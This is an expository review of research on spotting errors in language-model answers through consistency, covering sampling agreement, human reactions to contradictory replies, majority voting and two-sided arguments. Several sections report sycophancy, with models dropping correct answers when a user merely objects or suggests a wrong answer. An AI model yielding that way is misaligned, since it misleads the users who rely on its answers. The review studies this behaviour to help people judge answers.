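The low scores for semantic entropy follow almost directly from its definition, because entropy is zero when every sample means the same thing, and some right answers vary more than that. The results for other methods are more informative because those methods don't depend on comparing samples. The average probability of the tokens in an answer scored 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and using the probability it gave to "true", scored 0.53 to 0.75. Both methods did better on inconsistent errors in every comparison, so repeated errors seem harder to detect with any of these methods.

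Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As the total falls, a growing share of errors therefore comes without any disagreement. These were open models from 2024, but the GPT-4.1 results fit this pattern: the share of wrong answers with high agreement was much greater for gpt-4.1 than for the two smaller models. If the pattern holds for newer systems, users will see disagreement less often as models improve, and its absence will tell them little about the errors that remain.

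### How well the measures match human judgement

A program that compares two paragraphs can misjudge whether they agree. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements as a baseline. They chose 50 questions about short stories from a standard test set and 50 prompts from real chats, and generated ten responses to each with one of three small open models. They recruited 2,976 people, who each rated five pairs of responses for similarity of meaning on a six-point scale. At least five people rated each pair, and Wu and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest. They defined a response's consistency as its average similarity to the other nine responses, and a prompt's consistency as the average over its ten responses.

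They compared these ratings with four automatic measures of similarity. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore and the Universal Sentence Encoder compare numerical representations of the text. For individual pairs, the rank correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.75 overall. They reached 0.91 for one model on the story questions, but were lowest on the prompts from real chats, the material closest to everyday use, where none exceeded 0.70.

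For whole responses, the Universal Sentence Encoder matched the human ratings best of the existing measures, with a correlation of about 0.8, while semantic entropy did less well. Wu and colleagues also combined 16 scores calculated from the model's token probabilities. This combination did as well as the encoder without needing extra samples, but they had fitted it to the human ratings, so it would need testing on new prompts and models. They concluded that researchers should use human evaluation more widely because even the best measures were too imperfect.

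A measure that closely matches these ratings would not necessarily detect errors well, because participants judged similarity rather than contradiction. Wu and colleagues note that a question about how language models can help in daily life is likely to get more varied responses than one about where the first modern Olympic Games took place. A low consistency score on the first question would give a reader no reason to suspect an error. An interface that displays such scores would have both problems. Wu and colleagues treat consistency as separate from accuracy, though one may help to predict the other.

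### When an objection changes the answer

A user can also test an answer by objecting to it. Since the objection becomes part of the input, a reversal may show only that the model is yielding to the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues traced such reversals to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. It also cites a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues, in which asking only "are you sure?" changed an average of 46 percent of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

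A reversal is evidence against the first answer only if the model abandons wrong answers more often than right ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes "unsupported yielding", in which a model drops a right answer when the user offers no new information, from "rational updating", in which it corrects a wrong answer after the user supplies relevant evidence. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, found that a model's willingness to update does not by itself imply that it is selective about which answers it changes.

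Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested the user's objection separately from any suggested answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When the user replied only "I think that's wrong", the model abandoned 71 of the right answers and corrected 12 of the 81 wrong ones. It may also have replaced some wrong answers with other wrong ones. Even if it had changed all 81, only 53 percent of the answers it changed would have been wrong, compared with about 40 percent of all its first answers.

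In the same experiment, asking the model to answer again, but to keep its answer unless it was sure the answer was wrong, corrected none of the wrong answers and lost five right ones. Suggesting an answer had much more effect. When the user stated the right answer without calling the model's own answer wrong, the model corrected 57 errors, but it also abandoned 77 right answers when the user stated a plausible wrong one in the same way. A model's agreement with an answer the user suggested is therefore weak evidence that the answer is true. Tran found a similar contrast between re-asking and suggesting an answer in other open models, but most had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the exact rates may not apply to current commercial systems.

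Newer models differ widely in how they respond when a user objects to an answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in about 760,000 controlled runs. They compared each run with an identical one without the objection, because answers can change on a second request anyway. They tested six of the models on arithmetic questions with known answers, which required tracking two counters through a series of steps.

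On these questions, a mild objection made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. The gap was 51 points when the user stated the opposite answer instead. The model often redid the calculation after an objection. Only 15 percent of its replies showed numerical working without an objection, compared with 70 to 91 percent under four of the six politely worded objections. Of the replies with working, 85 to 94 percent ended on the right answer. When the user stated the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, and it switched in 98 percent of the replies that showed no working.

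A reversal by one model is thus good evidence that its first answer was wrong, while a reversal by another model from the same company is slight evidence that its first answer was right. Users can see whether a reply contains new working, which helps to distinguish a correction from mere agreement, but the working can also be wrong. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a faulty derivation as its own earlier answer, the model was less likely to abandon the error when challenged than if it had been given only the wrong result.

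Reversals also reflect how uncertain the model was beforehand. Huang and Zhang sampled ten of the models 21 times on each of 240 moral questions, which they did not score as right or wrong, and then had the user state the opposite view. The effect was about 40 points larger on questions where at least four of the 21 samples had disagreed with the majority than on questions where all 21 had agreed. A challenge therefore partly reveals disagreement that repeated sampling could have shown without any pressure. However, there were so many questions with unanimous samples that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opposing opinions affected most. Opposing opinions had no effect on Opus 5 at any level of uncertainty.

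Other tests of answers under challenge had more favourable results. In *AusClinBench*, most of the ten models kept a right answer after a one-line objection, and their answers to 15 questions were consistent across different wordings 67 to 93 percent of the time. These figures came from scripts outside the main test, so other researchers cannot reproduce them from it. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematical and medical questions. As summarized in *PARROT* (2025), overall sycophancy was about 58 percent, with more changes from wrong to right than from right to wrong. *SycEval* also found that simple objections led to the most corrections, while objections with citations led to the most new errors. A user who wants a second opinion from the same model can avoid much of this problem by repeating the question in a new chat without the objection.

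### From a contradiction to a probability

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an answer is wrong if it contains a contradiction. Suppose that 20 percent of a model's answers are wrong, and that contradictions appear in 25 percent of the wrong answers and 2 percent of the right ones. The 25 percent matches the result of an experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which 3 of 12 wrong explanations contained an inconsistency. The 2 percent is an assumption. Out of 1,000 answers, the counts would be as follows.

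| | Contains a contradiction | Contains none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Right | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Of the 66 answers with a contradiction, 50 are wrong. As a formula:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{contradiction}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.25}{0.20 \times 0.25 + 0.80 \times 0.02} \approx 0.76$$

A contradiction therefore raises the probability of error from 20 percent to about 76 percent. The absence of one lowers it only to 150 out of 934, or about 16 percent, because three quarters of the wrong answers contain no contradiction. In this example, finding no contradiction gives a reader almost no new reason to trust an answer.

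The 76 percent figure depends heavily on the assumed rate of contradictions among right answers. If that rate were 10 percent, the probability of error after a contradiction would be only 38 percent. The rate among wrong answers is also uncertain because it is based on 3 of 12 cases. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 53 percent, which would put the probability of error between 53 and 87 percent. The result also depends on the model's overall accuracy. If only 5 percent of its answers were wrong and the other rates stayed the same, a contradiction would raise the probability of error from 5 to about 40 percent.

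## Contradictions within a single answer

In the last example, a reader who found a contradiction would have had a strong reason to reject the answer. In 2024, Kim and colleagues studied whether people do reject answers for this reason. They first watched people use ChatGPT freely, then ran an experiment in which they controlled what each person read.

### Watching people use ChatGPT

Each of the 16 participants in the think-aloud study worked on three questions: one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one on mathematics. They used ChatGPT-4o, the latest version at the time. They could send as many messages as they liked and open any links in the replies, but could not search the web themselves.

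ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 attempts, and participants adopted it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and participants adopted it in 9 of those. In the remaining attempt, ChatGPT did not answer at first. Participants who adopted a wrong answer reported an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 reported by those who adopted a right one. Thirteen attempts are too few to estimate the rate of overreliance precisely, since the 95 percent confidence interval for 9 out of 13 runs from about 42 to 87 percent.

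The counts cover all wrong answers, with or without a contradiction, so the evidence about contradictions comes from individual participants. One, P11, saw inconsistencies in ChatGPT's answer and submitted a different one, explaining, "Since it doesn't answer these simple questions consistently, I don't trust it as much." On another question, P11 thought ChatGPT's explanation was good enough to hand in as homework. Kim and colleagues list P11 among the participants who knew less about language models but call P11 "high-knowledge" when quoting the remark, so it is unclear whether expertise played a part.

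When ChatGPT changed the date of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, P8 spent three more rounds verifying individual facts and reached the right answer. Kim and colleagues report that participants who observed inconsistencies, whether within one reply or between two, often asked follow-up questions like these. P8 saw the date change during the conversation, and P11's remark could describe either kind of inconsistency, so neither case is clearly a contradiction within a single reply.

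Participants then tried the same questions again using suggested prompts, such as "I think you are wrong. Try again." They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 attempts. The three changes were all from wrong to right, and in two of them ChatGPT had switched to the right answer. Participants' confidence changed much more often, rising in 19 attempts and falling in 8. Some felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, and some felt less sure because it had changed its answer.

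Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong. They had checked sources in seven of these cases and used other strategies in the other four, such as asking repeatedly about one piece of information. People may be more careful than usual when they have to explain their thinking to a researcher. Participants in this study checked sources 63.8 percent of the time, while those in the later online experiment clicked on them only 25.8 percent of the time.

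### The experiment with prepared replies

For the experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 adults in the United States and registered their analysis plan in advance. Each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, and read one reply to each question from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether the reply was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it linked to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time. The researchers did not tell participants this or give them feedback on their answers.

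To select hard questions, Kim and colleagues had 50 people answer 32 questions without help in a pilot study, then kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. The instructions warned participants that Theta's responses could be "inaccurate, incomplete, and inconsistent, even when they sound convincing". Participants could write a follow-up question but never saw a reply to it, so they could not use P8's method of resolving a conflict.

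Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write a right and a wrong explanation for each question. They then checked all 24 explanations and found contradictions, which they had not planted, in three of the wrong ones.

| Question | Theta's wrong answer | Conflicting details in the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil? | Yes | Brazil has about 213 million people and the continent about 430 million |
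| Which has a higher percentage of water, lungs or skin? | Skin | Skin is about 64% water and lungs about 83% |
| Do all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young? | Yes | Echidnas lay eggs too |

The three contradictions take different amounts of work to notice. The first requires a division, while the second only requires comparing the figures. However, the reply about lungs and skin also includes a passage that seems to explain the conflict away. It describes the lungs' 83 percent as "relative to their tissue composition" and claims that skin ranks higher because it covers so much of the body. A reader could easily accept this as a point about the total amount of water, although the question asks about percentages. Kim and colleagues report the results for the three questions together, so their results don't show which contradiction readers acted on most.

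Participants saw one of these three replies 155 times, or about once for every two people. The table compares these replies with the other wrong answers. The figures for answers without an explanation are averages of Kim and colleagues' separate results for replies with and without links.

| Wrong answer with | Times shown | Participants who agreed | Rating of the justification (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
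| No explanation | 616 | about 73% | about 3.4 |
| A consistent explanation | 461 | 83.3% | 5.59 |
| An inconsistent explanation | 155 | 69.7% | 5.13 |

Agreement was 13.6 percentage points lower when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent (*p* = 0.002). The paper also reports higher accuracy with contradictory explanations, at 30.3 percent against 16.7 percent, but this is the same finding, because there were only two possible answers and anyone who rejected the wrong one gave the right one.

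Participants rejected 47 of the 155 self-contradicting answers. At the rejection rate for consistent explanations, they would have rejected about 26, so the contradictions may account for about 21 extra rejections. Overreliance was lower, but participants still gave the same answer as Theta in the other 108 cases (about seven in ten), even though that answer conflicted with details in the reply they had just read. They also rated the justification well above the midpoint of the scale.

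The reply may not have persuaded all of these participants. For each of these questions, more than half of the people in the pilot study chose the wrong answer without help. Many of the 108 may also have reached the wrong answer on their own and read the reply only far enough to see that it agreed with them.

Some participants noticed the contradictions. Asked in the exit questionnaire why they had departed from Theta's answers, 19 mentioned contradictory responses, and one had worked out that Brazil's share was "closer to 50%". In three of 200 sampled follow-up questions, participants pointed out an inconsistency, for example by writing "213 isn't two thirds of 430." Both counts are low partly because fewer than half of the participants would have seen a contradictory reply (around 140, if the questions came up at random).

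### Compared with no explanation

In their introduction, Kim and colleagues claim that inconsistent explanations led to less overreliance than either consistent explanations or none. Their results section supports the comparison with consistent explanations, but its text reports no test against answers without explanations. In the table, overreliance is about 3.5 points lower with inconsistent explanations than with none. If every answer counts as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 11.5 points lower to 4.5 points higher, so the data are compatible with a modest reduction or none.

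On a more cautious reading, a consistent explanation raised agreement with a wrong answer by about ten points, and an inconsistent one did not raise it. Participants still thought that inconsistent explanations justified the answer much better than no explanation did, with ratings of about 5.1 and 3.4.

### Three questions against nine

Participants were randomly assigned to see a contradiction or not, but the contradictions always came with the questions about Brazil, body water and mammals, and the consistent explanations with the other nine. Any difference between the two sets of questions could therefore look like an effect of contradiction.

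For example, suppose that without help, 65 percent of people would choose the wrong answer to each of the nine questions, and 52 percent would to each of the three. Both figures fit the rule for selecting questions. If any explanation, consistent or not, raised agreement by 18 points, the rates would be 83 and 70 percent. These are almost exactly the observed rates, even though no reader in this example reacted to a contradiction.

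In their main analysis, Kim and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between questions. For the contradictions, they describe a simpler comparison of averages that does not. It would help to check agreement on the same three questions when Theta gave the wrong answer with no explanation, which should have happened about 154 times. If agreement was already near 60 percent in those cases, much of the gap would come from the questions. If it was near the average of 73 percent, the contradictions would be a more likely cause.

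The experiment also can't show whether contradictions improved people's judgement or just made them more suspicious in general, because none of the right answers contained a contradiction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that contradictions may occur less naturally in right answers.

### A warning, or the answer itself

In all three contradictory replies, the conflicting details were true and revealed the correct answer. Two people could therefore read the reply about Brazil and both answer "no" for different reasons. One might notice that the figures contradict the "yes", decide that Theta is unreliable and pick "no" because it is the only other option. The other might trust the figures, divide one by the other and use the result to correct the "yes". The experiment would record the same response for both, although only the first person would have treated the contradiction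 as a sign of unreliability.

These two readers would behave differently if the details were false. Suppose a reply correctly answered "no" but gave Brazil's population as 300 million out of 430 million. The second reader would calculate a share of about 70 percent and switch to the wrong answer. A reader who simply distrusted the reply might look for another source, if one were available. So the experiment may show that people can work from the details in a mostly wrong reply, which would help them only when those details are correct.

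A study could separate the two explanations by using contradictions that are irrelevant to the answer. For example, a reply could give the right populations but date the same census to 2010 in one sentence and 2022 in another. Readers couldn't use the dates to work out Brazil's share, so any fall in agreement would have to come from lower trust in the reply. Questions with four or five options would also help, because rejecting one answer would no longer amount to choosing the correct one.

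### Contradictions in right answers too

A follow-up experiment avoided the problem of comparing different questions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same 12 questions but prepared four replies to each: right and consistent, right and inconsistent, wrong and consistent, and wrong and inconsistent. (The lead author is Allison Chen, not the Valerie Chen who led the 2023 study of classifiers.) All the replies had explanations but no links. In August 2025, 604 US adults each answered eight questions and saw two replies of each type. None had a background in computer science, and they used language models no more than about twice a week.

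Three of the contradictory replies came from the earlier experiment. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write the others, with instructions to put the contradiction in the middle of the paragraph, where a careful reader would probably catch it and someone skimming would miss it. Some questions took several attempts. One of the resulting replies correctly answers "no" to the question about Brazil, then states a few sentences later that more than two thirds of the continent's population lives there.

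| | Consistent replies | Inconsistent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Theta | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Accuracy of participants' answers | 45.1% | 44.9% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–7) | 5.24 | 4.68 |
| Rating of the justification (1–7) | 5.42 | 4.20 |
| Wrote a follow-up question | 22.0% | 43.4% |
| Time spent on the question | 57 seconds | 77 seconds |

Agreement was about 23 points lower for inconsistent replies. Differences between questions can't explain the gap, because every question appeared in all four versions. This makes it much more likely that contradictions also had a real effect in the earlier experiment. More than six in ten answers still matched Theta's when the reply contradicted itself.

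Accuracy did not change, however, because participants also rejected more of the right answers. Chen and colleagues don't report agreement separately for all four types of reply, but their averages for agreement and accuracy allow a rough calculation. Participants agreed with about 80 percent of right answers when the reply was consistent and 57 percent when it was not. For wrong answers, they agreed with about 90 percent and 67 percent. The published averages are estimates from statistical models, so these results could be several points off, but they suggest that contradictions lowered agreement by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong.

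Contradictions may still be a useful cue despite this result. Chen and colleagues put them in half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so someone who noticed every contradiction and took each one as a warning could not have done better than someone who ignored them all. In ordinary use, contradictions should help more if they are more common in wrong answers, as they were in the original set of 24 replies.

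In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 50 wrong answers and 16 right ones contained a contradiction. If each contradiction lowered agreement by 23 points, users would adopt about 12 fewer wrong answers and about 4 fewer right ones, a net gain of about 8 good decisions. The gain is small because most wrong answers contain no contradiction, and because most readers adopt a contradictory answer anyway. The calculation assumes that readers would react to a natural contradiction as strongly as to one that Chen and colleagues designed for careful readers to catch.

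The reaction may be weaker outside the experiment. Half of the replies contained a contradiction, so participants saw four each, about eight times as many as in the earlier experiment. After finding one or two, they may have started to look for more. They also spent about 20 seconds longer on inconsistent replies and were about twice as likely to write a follow-up question after one. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in time between their three kinds of wrong answer. More people in the later experiment may therefore have noticed the conflicts and tried to resolve them. As before, participants received no response to their follow-up questions and had to choose an answer anyway. Had they been able to continue the conversation, as P8 did, some might have found out which statement was true.

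Several of the planted passages are also not strictly contradictions. The correct reply about gorillas denies that they have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans, then adds that "it might be that gorillas actually have more than twice as much hair". The correct reply about brain size attributes the opposing view to "some researchers". Saying that something might be true, or that some people believe it, doesn't contradict an answer that it is false. Readers may have taken these passages as signs of uncertainty. The 23-point drop therefore measures the effect of replies that support both options, which is a broader category than inconsistent replies.

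The experiment also doesn't show whether readers believed the conflicting passage or took it as a sign to distrust the whole reply. The passage generally pointed to the wrong option when Theta's answer was right, and to the right option when the answer was wrong, so either reaction would have moved readers away from Theta's answer. The results do show that following such a passage is risky, because nothing in the reply indicates whether the answer or the passage is wrong.

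### Whether a description of the model changes the reaction

Chen and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to test whether descriptions of language models affect how people use them. Before the questions, about three quarters of the participants watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, and the rest watched none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools for particular tasks, and one presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

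Overall agreement with Theta was about the same in all four groups, at 74 to 77 percent. The groups differed only when the researchers compared agreement with consistent and inconsistent replies. Participants who had watched the video about machines agreed with 87.3 percent of the consistent replies and 57.1 percent of the inconsistent ones. That gap was about 30 points, compared with 23 for all participants. The difference from the group that watched no video was statistically significant (*p* = 0.004).

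A plausible explanation is that people who think of a model as a text-generating mechanism are less inclined to assume that it has a coherent view behind its answer. In line with this, participants who credited language models with more cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and remembering, agreed with Theta more often. That is only a correlation, and the experiment tested neither why the video had an effect nor whether the effect of a single viewing lasted.

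Chen and colleagues suggest that such a video might help people stay vigilant. But the contradictions were equally common in right and wrong answers, so the lower agreement after the video does not by itself show better judgement. The effect was also modest. Agreement with inconsistent replies was about five points below the average for all participants, and agreement with consistent replies was about two points above it.

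### Contradictions in moral reasoning

Contradictions also lower agreement on questions that have no factual answer for the reply to reveal. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one moral scenario, consisting of a picture and a short text, with a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers first checked the reasoning for errors, then left some of it unchanged and edited the rest to add a contradiction, invent a detail or omit an important step.

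Participants' average agreement with the verdict, on a seven-point scale, was 4.21 when the reasoning was sound and 3.52 when it contained a contradiction. Their trust in the system to make similar judgements fell from 3.23 to 2.33. The population figures and percentages in the reasoning could not settle whether the behaviour was acceptable. The results therefore give some support to the view that a contradiction acts as a warning. This support is limited because a sentence that conflicts with the verdict can also be an argument for the opposite verdict. Invented details lowered agreement and trust slightly more than contradictions did, so participants may have been reacting to errors in general.

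Before giving these ratings, participants had to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They reported one in 69.0 percent of cases with a contradiction and 15.5 percent of cases with sound reasoning. In almost a third of the cases with a contradiction, they therefore missed it or did not regard it as an error. Park and colleagues argue that a quick yes-or-no question reflects how people check explanations in ordinary use. But the question prompts people to look for an error, and chatbot users, who get no such prompt, probably notice fewer contradictions. Asking about errors first may also have made participants more critical when they rated the verdict.

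Park and colleagues also used a wider definition of contradiction, which included conclusions that the earlier reasoning did not support. Such an argument can be poor without being inconsistent. But their 400 scenarios, divided among the four kinds of reasoning, were much more varied than the 12 factual questions, so a few unusual items are unlikely to have produced the result.

Park and colleagues also varied the wording of the reasoning, using either confident phrases such as "without doubt" or more neutral words such as "likely". Confident wording made participants less likely to report an error but had almost no effect on their agreement or trust. The estimated effect would lower a detection rate of 69 percent to about 58 percent.

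## Several conflicting answers from one model

Lee and colleagues studied how people react to contradictory answers by having 252 people in the United States and the United Kingdom read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

### One, two or three passages

ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote a passage for each answer. Lee and colleagues cut each passage to one paragraph of at most 180 words and matched the supporting details. For example, both passages stressed the role of universities and research institutions, but one named British institutions and the other German ones. ChatGPT then paraphrased each passage twice, which made three right passages and three wrong ones. Passages with the same answer therefore differed only in wording.

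The researchers used every possible sequence of right and wrong passages. There were two sequences for one passage, four for two and eight for three, which made 14 groups of 18 people. Participants first gave their own answer to the question. They then read the passages, answered three comprehension questions without searching for information, and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale.

Lee and colleagues found that people who read conflicting passages gave the AI lower ratings. In a regression that held other factors constant, inconsistency lowered ratings by an estimated 0.16 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval, 0.09 to 0.23), which is a small effect. Most of the participants who commented on a conflict took it as a sign that the AI did not understand the subject. One asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?" Others still found the reasoning sound.

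*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found that displaying several responses at once had no statistically significant effect on how people perceived a system. Participants were more willing to accept disagreement between responses when they had asked for advice, where two different answers can both be good.

### What the comprehension scores measured

Average comprehension scores were similar whether the passages agreed or conflicted, but in the regression, conflicting passages were associated with higher comprehension (coefficient 0.13, 95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20). In separate regressions, this gain appeared with two passages (coefficient 0.11) but not with three.

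These scores partly measured whether participants ended up with the right facts. The three questions asked for the main answer, a detail that differed between the British and German versions, and a detail that was the same in every passage. Scores on the main question rose steeply with the share of correct passages, which suggests that Lee and colleagues marked it against the true answer. If so, someone who read two passages naming Germany and answered "Germany" lost the point despite understanding both passages.

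The question about the shared detail is the best test of careful reading, because its answer did not depend on which country a participant believed. Inconsistency had no significant effect on scores for that question. The gains came from the main question (0.24) and the detail that differed (0.15). Several participants reported that the conflict made them stop and think, but the scores provide little evidence that they understood the text better.

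The regression also includes overlapping variables. Passages conflict exactly when a third, half or two thirds of them are right, and Lee and colleagues list an indicator for inconsistency as well as one for each of these shares. The regression therefore cannot separate the effect of conflict from the effect of the share that is right. With two passages, every conflicting pair contains one right passage. Such a pair should help a reader who would otherwise have seen two wrong passages and harm one who would have seen two right ones, so the coefficient depends on which comparison gets more weight. The simple averages are a safer guide, and they show lower ratings of the AI but no clear gain in comprehension.

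Lee and colleagues also reweighted their data to simulate models that are right between 50 and 98 percent of the time. At every level, comprehension was higher with two passages than with one, and lower with three. They suggest that three passages overloaded readers, who then skimmed or went with the majority. But the simulation reuses the same 252 people and the same question, so it can't show whether two passages would also work better than three on other subjects.

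### Who changed their answer

The researchers also counted how many participants switched from their first answer to the one in most of the passages. They left out people who saw one passage for each country, because those participants had no majority to follow.

| Passages | Majority answer | First answer differed | Switched to the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Right | 12 | 11 |
| One | Wrong | 3 | 3 |
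| Two that agree | Right | 14 | 14 |
| Two that agree | Wrong | 7 | 7 |
| Three that agree | Right | 12 | 11 |
| Three that agree | Wrong | 9 | 8 |
| Three that conflict | Right | 38 | 27 |
| Three that conflict | Wrong | 16 | 11 |

Without a conflict, 54 of 57 participants switched (95 percent), compared with 38 of 54 (70 percent) when three passages conflicted. The gap is 24 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 11 to 38. Among participants who read three passages that agreed, 19 of 21 switched. Using only this group as the comparison narrows the gap to 20 points and widens the interval to between 3 and 38.

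Conflict reduced switching by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. The share who switched fell from 95 to 71 percent when the majority was right and from 95 to 69 percent when it was wrong. As in the experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues, participants relied less on the AI overall but did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The groups are too small to rule out a difference, though. The 69 percent is 11 out of 16, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 44 to 86 percent.

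The table counts only switches between right and wrong answers, so it excludes anyone who first guessed France and then adopted Germany. All the results come from a single question whose correct answer was some participants' home country. Those participants may have been unusually ready to believe that answer or unusually reluctant to give it up.

Some participants said they chose between conflicting passages by counting how often each answer appeared. One wrote, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages." Others chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, or the one that matched what they already believed. Logic and fluency were poor guides because ChatGPT had written both versions and the researchers had matched their details. Prior belief was no better for most people, since only about 20 percent of participants in a pilot study knew or guessed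 the answer. Counting can work only under certain conditions.

### When to follow the majority

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, apply an eighteenth-century result about voting to repeated questions and to groups of AI systems. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of samples grows. If right and wrong answers are equally likely before the vote, the chance that the majority is right, given a lead of *d* votes, is

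$$P(\text{majority right}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}$$

Only the lead matters, so a vote of 8 to 6 is as informative as a vote of 2 to 0.

| Vote | Lead | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2–1 | 1 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 8–6 | 2 | 98.8% | 84.5% | 30.8% |
| 3–0 | 3 | 99.9% | 92.7% | 22.9% |

Under these assumptions, a two-to-one majority is exactly as reliable as a single sample, because one of the two matching answers cancels out the conflicting one. Participants who saw three conflicting passages therefore had no better evidence than those who saw one. They also had some reason to be more cautious, because real models are less accurate on some questions than on others, and a conflict suggests that *p* is low for that question.

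A majority answer can still be reliable when the vote is split. With 20 samples and *p* = 0.9, Sasahara and colleagues calculate that the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, yet at least two samples differ from it in about 61 percent of cases. A user who distrusted every split vote would reject many correct answers.

The probability *p* refers to one question, not to a model's average accuracy. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time on average. If its chance of being right is 70 percent on every question, a majority of three samples is right 78 percent of the time. If its chance is 90 percent on two thirds of the questions and 30 percent on the rest, the average is the same, but the majority is right only 72 percent of the time. Voting lowers accuracy on the harder questions from 30 to 22 percent, and more samples would lower it further. Voting therefore can't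 correct errors that recur across samples.

With more than two options, the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, even if its probability is below one half. Voting then helps if that answer is right and hurts if it isn't. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often each happens by sampling two small open models 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, at a temperature of 0.7.

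| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of the majority of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy where agreement was highest | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Voting made the right answer less likely on more than half of the questions, but large gains on a minority of questions raised average accuracy slightly. Both models were weak on this test, where guessing among four options would score 25 percent. With a more accurate model, voting should do harm on fewer questions.

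Even when a sample from Qwen disagreed with the most common answer, the model had usually given its chosen letter a far higher probability than any other letter. By the time the model produces the letter, it has already written reasoning that leads to it. Bahuguna found that, among samples for the same question, this probability margin did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so showing users the probability of each final letter would not have helped them choose between the conflicting answers.

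### Arguments for and against a claim

A developer can also create a conflict deliberately by prompting a model to argue both that a claim is true and that it is false. Unlike sampling, this produces opposing arguments about every claim, however confident the model is, so the conflict can't indicate error. Readers have to compare the arguments themselves.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested this format with 80 online workers in five groups of 16. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection written to fool people. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw, respectively, passages from Wikipedia, an ordinary explanation with a verdict, both the passages and the explanation, and arguments for both sides. GPT-3.5 wrote all the explanations and arguments using the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs,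 and its ordinary explanations gave the right verdict on 78 percent of the claims.

The table shows how often participants judged claims correctly, split by whether the ordinary explanation was right. The split applies to every group, including groups that never saw that explanation.

| What participants saw | Ordinary explanation right | Ordinary explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
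| Ordinary explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and ordinary explanation | 87% | 43% |

Compared with an ordinary explanation, arguments for both sides raised accuracy by 21 percentage points when that explanation was wrong and lowered accuracy by 14 points when the explanation was right. Both differences were statistically significant. The ordinary explanation was right 78 percent of the time and wrong 22 percent. Weighting the figures in the table by these rates gives an overall accuracy of about 69 percent with both sides and 76 percent with the ordinary explanation.

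The net effect depends on how accurate the model is. If the ordinary explanation is right with probability *a*, showing both sides loses 14*a* points and gains 21(1 − *a*). These are equal at *a* = 0.6, so on these figures the format helps only if the model is right less than 60 percent of the time. That threshold is a rough estimate because each group had 16 people. The loss makes sense because a reader of an ordinary explanation can adopt its verdict, while a reader of two arguments has to choose between them.

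Participants most often chose the side that seemed stronger, which made up 41.8 percent of the reasons they gave. This worked badly when the model invented evidence. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The argument for the claim included the same ranking with a citation to Wikipedia, while the argument against it had the correct ranking, fifth. A reader who didn't already know the ranking could not tell from the text which figure was correct.

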